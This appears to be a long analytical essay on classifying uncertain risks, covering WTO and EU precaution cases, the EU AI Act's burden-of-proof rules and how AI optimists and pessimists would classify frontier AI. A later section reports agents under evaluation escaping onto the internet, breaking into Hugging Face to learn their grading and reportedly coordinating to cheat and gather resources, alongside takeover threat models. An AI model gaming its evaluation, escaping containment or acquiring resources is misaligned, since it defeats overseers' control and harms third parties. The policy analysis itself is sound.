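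In *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* (2003), the panel consulted four scientific experts and found that the risk from the apples at issue was negligible and that Japan's rules lacked sufficient evidence. Japan also argued that if the evidence did not support its rules, they should count as provisional, because research had left some uncertainties unresolved. The panel replied that scientists and growers had about 200 years of experience with fire blight.

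Japan appealed and lost. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that evidence is insufficient only if its quantity or quality does not allow an adequate risk assessment. Doubt that remains after plenty of research does not meet this test. Japan therefore needed a proper assessment, and its existing one was inadequate because Japan had not specifically evaluated the chance of apples bringing in the disease.

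This distinction is narrower than IRGC's. An official using the four classes could call a much-studied risk uncertain if analysts still had little confidence in their estimates, but a WTO member can't use Article 5.7 for that reason alone.

The panel had to take a side on one scientific question, how much was known about fire blight, in order to apply the test. But Japan and the United States could both question the experts, and the panel had to publish its reasons. These procedures did not remove the circularity, but they let the losing side see where the panel had made its choice.

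### When an assessment already exists

In 2006 a panel ruled on nine bans by six EU countries on genetically modified products that the EU had already approved. The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought the complaint. The EU defended the bans as provisional measures.

The EU's scientific committees had assessed the products before approval. They had also considered the six countries' reasons for the bans and saw no need to change their conclusions. Because the committees had carried out a risk assessment, the panel inferred that there was enough evidence for one. The bans therefore could not be provisional, and the countries had no risk assessments that supported the bans. The panel did not rule on whether the products were safe.

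The EU argued that a legislature seeking more protection may need more evidence before it can call the evidence sufficient. The panel rejected this, holding that evidence is sufficient if assessors can use it to assess the risk, however cautious the government wishes to be. Otherwise, a government could keep any ban provisional by raising its standards.

Whether an assessment exists is a convenient test because anyone can check. But a standard study can miss the effect the critics fear, and under this test the assessors' report would then count against the critics. As a partial remedy, the panel said that if the scientists who carried out an assessment have stated little confidence in it, a government may consider that when deciding how strict to be.

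### How many scientists a government needs

A longer dispute concerned the EU's ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, which the United States and Canada challenged. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a government may act in good faith on a scientific view that departs from the mainstream, if the view comes from qualified and respected sources.

The EU lost anyway. Most of the studies it cited were about the cancer risk from hormones in general, not from residues in meat. One expert estimated that the residues would cause breast cancer in about one woman in a million, but he had not studied them himself, and the Appellate Body did not think his opinion was enough to support the ban. A single dissenting expert's opinion might have been accepted if it had been based on evidence about the residues.

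The EU kept the ban. From 1999 the United States and Canada were allowed to retaliate with extra duties on European goods, up to US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million a year. The EU commissioned 17 studies and in 2003 changed the legal basis of the ban, calling it definitive for one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional for the other five. Then it brought its own complaint about the duties.

International bodies had already assessed those five hormones, so the panel asked whether evidence that was once sufficient could become insufficient. It thought this would take a "critical mass" of new findings. In 2008 the Appellate Body called this threshold too inflexible, because new research can make an old assessment unreliable without overturning everything scientists previously believed. This softens the 2006 ruling, since an existing assessment no longer settles the matter permanently.

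The Appellate Body also explained how a panel should treat minority science. The panel should not decide which scientists are right. It should check four things:

- which scientific opinion the government relied on;
- whether that opinion comes from a respected source and counts as legitimate science by the standards of the field, even if most of the field disagrees with it;
- whether the reasoning is objective and coherent;
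- whether the conclusions are strong enough to support the measure.

This is a workable way to decide who counts as an expert, unless two fields claim the same hazard or critics reject the field's standards.

The panel's choice of experts was also a problem. Two of them had taken part in the international evaluations that the EU was disputing, and the Appellate Body ruled that consulting them had been unfair to the EU. It also found that it could not decide whether the ban was lawful, because the panel had made too many errors. In 2009 the EU and the United States settled the matter with a larger import quota for beef from untreated cattle. The ban stayed in place, and neither side had accepted the other's science.

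### Overruling the official scientists

Within the EU, governments have more freedom to disagree with their advisers. In 1998 Denmark banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Danish officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related human medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish evidence did not justify a ban. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, still withdrew the antibiotic's authorisation across the EU in December 1998.

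Pfizer, the only producer, sued. In *Pfizer v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It said the ministers needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and enough evidence to conclude on an objective basis that there was a risk. Pure conjecture was not enough, but they did not need proof that the risk was real or that it would be serious.

The ministers could also reject the committee's conclusion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the committee's opinion. They had used parts of the committee's own report and reports from other expert bodies. The court said the final decision belonged to the ministers because the committee had scientific authority but no democratic responsibility. The court would intervene only if the ministers had made a manifest error.

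Ministers have some freedom to pick the experts they prefer, since a large scientific literature will often contain a respectable report on either side. But they must give their reasons in writing, and public worry alone is not enough. A company can challenge those reasons in court.

In the 2006 trade ruling, the official committees' work counted against governments that disagreed with it, whereas in Pfizer's case the ministers could use the committee's evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. This is partly because the tribunals were asked different questions, but a government that wants to act on a disputed risk would much rather defend itself under the Pfizer test.

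### Listed systems under the EU AI Act

Unlike IRGC's scheme, the EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI by how much harm it might do. The legal process is similar to that in the earlier cases, but a company can make the first classification.

The Act contains a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An AI system on the list counts as high-risk, and its provider, the company that develops it or has it developed, must meet requirements on testing, data and human oversight. But a provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the conditions. The system must do one of the following:

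- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment on the list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (Paul, Weiss, 2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat the exemption as narrow and require an AI agent to qualify for it as a whole, so a provider can't exempt an agent by pointing to one harmless component.

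Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications into folders by date and language. It could call this a narrow procedural task, write down its assessment and register the software in an EU database. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think the software really ranks candidates, it can investigate, reclassify the software and order the company to comply. The authority can also fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. If the same company built both the software and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office generally takes the authority's place.

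The company's own view therefore stands until an official has grounds to question it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made it a little harder for outsiders to find those grounds. Providers must still register exempted systems and state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the database. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

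Nobody has had a chance to test this arrangement because the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including the exemption. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Models that carry a presumption

For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, the starting position is reversed. *Article 51* of the Act creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A model with such capabilities is classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models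 against theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider may also argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the provider has not shown that the risk is absent, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class.

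A provider whose model needed a lot of computing power but turned out mediocre has a reasonable case, because it can submit test results showing that the model is far behind the leaders. The developer of one of the most capable models can't make that argument, so it has the much harder task of showing that its model poses no systemic risk. Experts disagree about how to measure such risks, and the developer loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

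The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for the class or poses a concrete risk at EU level, but it must give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission still decides whether to designate the model, using criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

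A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons. It could also challenge the designation in the EU courts. A court that followed the approach in Pfizer's case would check the Commission's reasoning and evidence without deciding for itself how dangerous the model was.

No contested designation appears to have become public by early December 2026. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

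The scientific panel is also new; its members took office in June. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment. The November notice mentions no alert about a particular model, but an alert would not necessarily have been announced there.

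The AI Office will depend heavily on information from providers. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly define what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and that providers do not have to disclose the choices behind them, such as when to stop testing. This matters more for models below the threshold, because the Commission has to make the case for designating them and the provider may hold most of the relevant results. Above the threshold, the provider has to produce the evidence.

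### Who pays for the doubt

These arrangements produce a class while experts still disagree, because they specify in advance what happens when nobody can prove much.

| Situation | Position if the evidence stays inconclusive | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| WTO: too little evidence for a risk assessment | A provisional restriction can continue, subject to review | Exporters |
| EU: authorised product with credible signs of risk | Ministers may withdraw it | The manufacturer |
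| AI Act: listed system that its provider has exempted | The exemption stands | People the system affects, if the provider is wrong |
| AI Act: model above the computing threshold | The model counts as a systemic risk | The developer |
| AI Act: model below the threshold | The model stays outside the class unless the Commission designates it | The public, if the model is dangerous |

Two models with equally disputed dangers can therefore end up in different classes because one is just above the threshold and the other just below it. Legislators have placed the burden of proof on a different party in each case, and that party loses if the dispute is not resolved.

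Even the burden of proof can be uncertain. In the apples dispute, the panel expected Japan to show that the evidence was insufficient. The 2006 panel instead expected the complaining countries to show that the EU's bans did not qualify as provisional. Either approach is defensible, but the choice matters greatly to a government with weak evidence.

A simple calculation shows what a legislator has to decide. Let *p* be the probability that a product is dangerous, *M* the cost of leaving a dangerous product unrestricted, and *F* the cost of restricting a safe one. If restriction prevents the harm, it has the lower expected cost when

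*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose one legislator thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless restriction. She should favour restriction once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. A colleague who thinks it is only twice as bad should wait until the probability exceeds 33%. If both put the probability at 20%, they agree about the evidence but want opposite presumptions. Criminal courts, by contrast, treat a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would imply convicting only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

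An uncertain risk may have no reliable value of *p* to put into the formula. A legislator must still choose a default, and in doing so treats one kind of mistake as more tolerable than the other. People who disagree about how bad the worst outcome could be will often disagree about the default as a result.

Legislators also often choose a presumption that puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, because that party can meet the burden more easily and would otherwise have a motive to hide the evidence. This is a good argument for asking an AI developer to produce its test results. It is a weaker argument for making the developer prove that a danger does not exist, because tests that find nothing may simply have been poor.

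A court also needs some power over the losing side. After losing in 1998, the EU kept its hormone ban for years and accepted the duties instead of lifting the ban. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal, unless the two sides have agreed on another way to settle the case.

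## How AI optimists and pessimists would classify frontier AI

Many people who work on AI would not have started from the AI Act's presumption about models trained with a lot of computing power. Some think ordinary law can deal with nearly everything such a model might do, while others think nobody should build more powerful ones.

AI optimists and pessimists disagree about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Optimists expect ordinary measures to keep its dangers manageable, while pessimists expect a catastrophe unless governments halt or tightly restrict its development. Neither camp uses IRGC's classes or the four screening questions from 2004, so the classes suggested below are inferred from each camp's arguments, and people in either camp might reject them.

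### Why optimists expect ordinary measures to work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a well-known case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think it may transform society while people keep control of it by familiar means. New AI methods can appear suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take decades to turn them into products and change how their staff work. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories first.

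Slow adoption gives regulators time to see what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the companies that build and use AI to prevent most accidents, and they want safety rules where the market gives companies too little reason to do so. They note that Waymo, the self-driving car company with the strongest reputation for safety, also did best commercially, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They treat social media as a less encouraging precedent, which shows that a technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be handled badly. Researchers still can't agree on how much harm it causes, and regulators have been slow to act.

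"AI as Normal Technology" treats catastrophic misalignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster, as a separate case. It calls this a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares the risk to that of asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question.

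Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the usual story of how such a disaster would happen. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. Pessimists reply that a more capable system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some models already deceive people, but regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly with AI's help.

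These reasons suggest that everyday accidents belong in a class close to "simple". A regulator would apply existing law and add rules where they were missing.

Catastrophic misalignment is harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor say there are no similar past events and no precise models from which to estimate its probability, which is almost IRGC's definition of an uncertain risk. But if research can reduce the uncertainty, as it did for the asteroid, the later version of the scheme classes the risk as complex and returns it to the experts. "Complex" seems the best fit, though an imperfect one, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the two camps to keep disagreeing whatever the evidence shows.

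### Why pessimists expect a catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers grow AI models instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what goals the model will pursue. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and then invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally strange results in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It would need energy and materials to pursue its goals, and people would die as a side effect.

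Pessimists don't claim to know when or how AI would take over. If you play chess against a much stronger program, you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. Pessimists also think testing can't make frontier AI development safe, because engineers can practise only on models too weak to take over, and their methods would then have to work the first time on one that was strong enough.

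On these premises, superintelligence is definitely a serious threat, so the answer to the first screening question is yes. A presumption of prevention then applies, and officials need not ask the other three questions.

IRGC's four classes give a less obvious result because they leave out severity. Yudkowsky and Soares think they know what will cause the harm and that it is nearly certain, which makes the risk look simple. But they also say that nobody understands how the models work, which makes it look uncertain. As with earthquakes, the class depends on the question being asked. Yudkowsky and Soares think they know what would happen if someone built superintelligence with present methods, but not when someone will build it.

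### The middle position and the screening questions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes neither side and describes an uncertain risk. It says that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. In February, it judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at some of them, such as working without supervision. Policymakers therefore face what it calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose measures that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, they may be too late.

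A "middle" position is not necessarily halfway between the optimists and the pessimists. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists Bengio among the people who praised the book, although the report he chaired does not adopt the book's conclusion.

The table applies the 2004 screening questions from within each position.

| Question | Optimists (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Pessimists (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Middle position (International AI Safety Report) |
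|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely a serious threat? | No | Yes | Not established |
| Scientifically uncertain? | No for everyday accidents; yes, for now, for catastrophic misalignment | Question not reached | Yes |
| Complex or large in scale? | Yes for harms that spread through society | Question not reached | Question not reached |
| Ambiguous? | Partly, where values differ | Question not reached | Question not reached |
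| Resulting procedure | Standard or extended assessment for most harms; precautionary appraisal for catastrophic misalignment | Presumption of prevention | Precautionary appraisal |

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to precautionary appraisal, the result at the end of their own column, because it puts the burden of persuasion on developers. They think both precaution and advance risk analysis suit AI badly, since nobody can establish the risks before people start using the technology. Under the 2004 procedure, however, that same ignorance is the reason for precaution. BfR's doubts about bisphenol A had the same awkward effect of supporting precaution. An optimist could avoid this result by claiming to know that the catastrophe won't happen, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that.

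An official outside both camps would probably put AI in the last column. She could not call it "definitely" a serious threat while qualified people denied it, and one sign of scientific uncertainty is enough to answer yes to the second question. All three positions include such a sign. Optimists say there is no sound basis for a probability, pessimists say nobody understands the models, and those in the middle say the evidence is incomplete.

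So frontier AI resembles the untested solvent in that people who disagree about the danger agree that little is known. The pessimists, however, would say that they don't know how the models work but think they know the outcome. They would lose the preventive route because others disagree, including people at companies that profit from AI.

### Opposite verdicts in the same class

If an agency asked optimists and pessimists only how well they understood AI's main danger, it might get the same answer from both, and that answer would point towards the simple class. An optimist who thinks AI's dangers are the usual ones of fraud, faulty products and careless companies would say they are well understood. A pessimist who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would say that danger is well understood too.

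Neither camp's version of the risk is quite simple by IRGC's definition, because people disagree about how to handle it. But each camp can blame that disagreement on the other's mistake. An optimist can say that regulating AI would be routine if people stopped worrying about science-fiction scenarios, while a pessimist can say that if people understood what superintelligence would do, banning it would be as routine as banning a poison.

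AI optimists and pessimists disagree only at the evaluation step, about whether the risk is tolerable. An agency could therefore record that they agree on the class, then find that the optimists wanted product liability and the pessimists wanted a worldwide halt.

Pessimists would also have reason to distrust the procedure for the simple class, since most of the industry experts who would take part work for the companies the pessimists want to stop.

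### Why both camps may reject "ambiguous"

Calling frontier AI ambiguous requires more than disagreement between the camps, because the label treats each side's view as legitimate. Yudkowsky and Soares think their opponents have made an error of fact. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse does not want a citizen panel to look for a position halfway between hers and that of the people who want to drive across. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone would still die if a compromise let companies build superintelligence more slowly with the same methods.

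They do want to involve the public in another sense. They and their colleagues gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book for its first anniversary, and they report with some pride that a member of Congress held it up in the chamber. But persuading people that a danger is real is different from asking them to weigh two reasonable interpretations of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to accepting the label. They recommend "value pluralism", which means choosing policies that people with very different values can accept. They also say the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle would usually stop a government from requiring licences for AI models because of the pessimists' belief, though a citizen panel with an open agenda might favour licences. Another optimist could reject the label outright because it makes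 a speculative scenario sound like one of two respectable readings of the evidence.

There is also the practical objection that a public process usually aims for compromise, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is unlikely to work here. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many services dependent on the same software. Making models widely available would spread the power but increase the danger pessimists fear.

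### Classifying AI's risks separately

Renn and colleagues allow officials to appraise different aspects of one threat in different ways. This approach seems to suit frontier AI, since hacking, unemployment and loss of control involve different causes and kinds of evidence.

**Cyber misuse.** In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to help defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they point out that security tools anyone could download had been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. They write that the world adapted, although for a time teenagers could take down major websites.

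By September, Kapoor and Narayanan were more worried. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say it is plausible that AI agents will upset the balance between attack and defence, and they call for urgent action. Among the pessimists, Yudkowsky and colleagues say that Anthropic's Mythos model had the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026. Both camps now take the danger seriously. AI-enabled hacking is mostly a complex risk, because investigators can count attacks and measure how fast companies repair their software, but it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage as the models improve.

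**Job loss.** Economists can measure employment but disagree about how many jobs AI will eventually replace, so this too is largely a complex risk. It is also partly ambiguous, because people who accept the same forecast can disagree about whether cheaper services justify the loss of an occupation and who should compensate the workers. Someone can also be an optimist about one part of AI and not another. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will affect the labour market slowly, but he thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell.

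The optimists call a catastrophic loss of human control speculative and the pessimists call it nearly certain, which is almost the same disagreement as the original dispute.

Separating the risks still helps, because an agency can work on hospital computer security or retraining without first deciding whether superintelligence would kill everyone. But whether to separate them is itself part of the dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan say the safety community treats rogue agents as inherently catastrophic because it assumes an endless list of risks will follow from them. They would rather name specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against each one. A pessimist would reply that a superintelligence could find a way to cause harm that nobody had listed. An official who drops loss of control because its specific harms appear elsewhere has accepted the optimists' argument.

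The separate risks also involve the same models. An official studying cyber misuse might want small hospitals and volunteer programmers to have powerful AI for defence, while a colleague studying loss of control might want to tightly restrict access to the same model. They can appraise the two risks in parallel, but the government can't follow both recommendations.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

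In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes AI catastrophes by how they would develop. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources it needs. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example of the second kind is set in 2040. Fake news has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would have ended civilisation by itself, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

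The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no probability, but it shows how classifying risks separately might fail. One agency could correctly classify household hacking as a complex risk, and another could correctly do the same for unemployment, without anyone studying their combined effects. An official could list the combination as a separate risk. It would probably belong in the uncertain class for now, since Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and wants researchers to test the idea with simulations.

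For decisive risks, she proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of monitors that watch different sectors and share what they find. Her proposal gives each camp something it wants but doesn't settle the dispute about central control. Narayanan and Kapoor say their emphasis on gradual social harms roughly matches hers, though they doubt that such harms would be existential. They also count the concentration of power among those harms, so central control meant to prevent a sudden catastrophe might contribute to a gradual one.

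### Complex systems and complex risks

Some researchers think the debate should start from the study of complex systems, such as ant colonies and financial markets, in which many interacting parts produce results that are hard to predict from the parts alone. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI is such a system. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they use more data and computing power, but they can't predict which abilities will appear. Models also learn from text that other models have written, so errors can build up from one generation to the next. When thousands of products depend on one model, a single defect can affect all of them.

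Kolt and colleagues say that governments face "deep uncertainty" about AI because nobody can reliably forecast what it will do. That makes AI an uncertain risk in IRGC's terms. AI may be called complex in another sense, but IRGC reserves its complex class for risks that experts can in principle quantify.

Their recommendations fit that class as well. They want regulators to be able to act early, on incomplete information, and to adjust the rules as they learn. They compare this to a lockdown, which works best near the start of an epidemic, when officials know least about the disease. An optimist could accept the comparison for a fault in a popular trading program and still deny that it applies to superintelligence.

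The case for putting frontier AI in IRGC's complex class comes from safety engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies an established method of hazard analysis to the loss of control over AI. Analysts using the method treat people, organisations and machines as one control structure and look for ways control could fail. They might ask who can stop an agent, how that person would learn that it had done something wrong, and whether the order to stop would arrive in time. The answers can reveal causes without giving a probability. For the systems companies run today, that may be enough to justify calling the risk complex. Pessimists would say that the method assumes an operator can still stop the machine.

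Paz (2025) argues in the working paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that fixed risk classes are a mistake for AI, because companies redesign their products around the categories. A firm might divide a strictly regulated system into several parts that each escape the rules. The argument is mainly theoretical, but plausible.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation graded them. Both camps accept these basic facts, so the incident is a useful test of whether new evidence can bring their classifications closer.

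Yudkowsky and colleagues present it as part of a longer escape. They say agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and coordinated in large groups to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They adopt the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over the summer. To a pessimist, the agents behaved roughly as the theory predicts, because they pursued a goal nobody intended and gathered the means to achieve it.

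Kapoor and Narayanan call the break-in primarily a security story. They say that known methods of control would have prevented it and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. They also find it somewhat reassuring, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. They would expect this from a gradual process with plenty of warnings. A pessimist could accept all of this and still expect more capable agents to hide their traces better.

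Others object to the language itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Patel's account "dangerously misleading", but agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must test them more safely. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses Seth's criticism. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed the breach. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who adopt this language may help the company build its defence.

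The words investigators use to describe a case affect how it is classified. If they describe a company that failed to secure its equipment, the case resembles a chemical leak, and ordinary law seems adequate. If they describe machines that escaped, it resembles the release of a new organism, which is one of IRGC's examples of an uncertain risk.

The dispute over the incident looks like interpretative ambiguity to an onlooker, since people are drawing different conclusions from the same events. The incident did change the optimists' views somewhat. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. These concessions bring them closer to treating cyberattacks by AI agents as an uncertain risk,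 but they still don't accept that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

It is hard to say what kind of incident would lead optimists and pessimists to agree. Optimists expect warnings to arrive while the damage is still small. Pessimists can expect the same until an AI is strong enough to win a conflict with humans, so a series of minor break-ins would fit both predictions.

### From liability law to a ban

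Each classification would support different policies, some of which governments or legislators are already pursuing.

| Classification of frontier AI | Who might accept it | Policies it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and tolerable | Optimists, for everyday accidents | Liability law; existing product safety rules |
| Complex | Safety engineers; Narayanan and Kapoor, if research can resolve the question | Independent testing; hazard analysis; safety standards for AI development |
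| Uncertain | The middle position; Kolt and colleagues | Early and adjustable limits; containment; monitoring; preparation for shocks |
| Ambiguous | An onlooker, but perhaps neither camp | Citizen panels; public advisory committees |
| Simple and intolerable, or definitely a serious threat | Pessimists | A ban on superintelligence |

The break-in led to proposals from several rows. Kapoor and Narayanan want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. California sued OpenAI in November, and the *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can decide that claim without knowing whether superintelligence is possible. But liability applies after harm has occurred, so it would not help with a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

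MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, want the government to oversee how companies develop and test models, because the July incident happened before any public release. They propose scientifically based research protocols. These suit a complex risk if experts know enough to write good ones. Singh notes that OpenAI has backed mandatory independent verification under a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act.

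Even if both camps accepted the uncertain class, they would probably want different parts of its strategy of precaution and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main policy, including better computer security and early warning systems, and they oppose most advance restrictions on who may build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want those restrictions because they don't think any amount of preparation would help against a superintelligence. An official who assigned frontier AI to the uncertain class would still have to choose between these policies.

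In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the pessimists' remedy as a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

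The ban resembles the presumption of prevention in the 2004 scheme, but that presumption allows exceptions for an overriding social need. A sponsor who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone could hardly allow an exception for medical research. The precursor traits work like the filters for persistent chemicals, since officials could look for them without proving that a system was dangerous. But the cut-offs for those filters came from settled cases, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to draw on. *Reason* objects that the traits would cover systems people already use. An optimist would consider that a false alarm, while a pessimist may think a precursor test is supposed to catch systems early.

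One argument for a ban is that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies it, because a catastrophe would be so much worse than a needless restriction. If a catastrophe were 1,000 times as bad, the formula for choosing a legal default would favour restriction at any probability above about 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation as well as the estimates people put into it. They say nobody can reliably measure the benefits a society would give up, and that restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely by leaving the world dependent on a few companies.

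Their May essay offers a different test, based on how extraordinary an intervention is. An intervention is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who would not be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. By this test, the bill is less extreme than it sounds. It acts on anticipated harm, but Congress would have to pass it in the normal way. Whether developers would be directly responsible depends on whether the harm comes from misuse or loss of control. When a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer is only indirectly responsible. When a company's own AI escapes, the developer is more directly responsible because no criminal is involved, so the optimists' argument for holding OpenAI liable also supports restricting developers first.

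## What studies of AI experts show about the source of their disagreement

The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in looked like interpretative ambiguity, but it involved only a few well-known writers. Officials classifying frontier AI need to know why experts in general disagree. If experts differ over the facts, the risk looks uncertain, or complex if research could settle the matter in time. If they agree on the facts but differ over what to tolerate, the risk looks ambiguous.

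These explanations lead to different predictions. People who disagree about facts should be able to name findings that would change their minds, while those who disagree about values should give similar probabilities and recommend different policies. A third possibility, which the four-class scheme handles badly, is that two people share data and values but start from different expectations about how the world works. They will give very different probabilities, and most findings they could hope for in the next few years will not lead them to agree.

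### How far apart the experts are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

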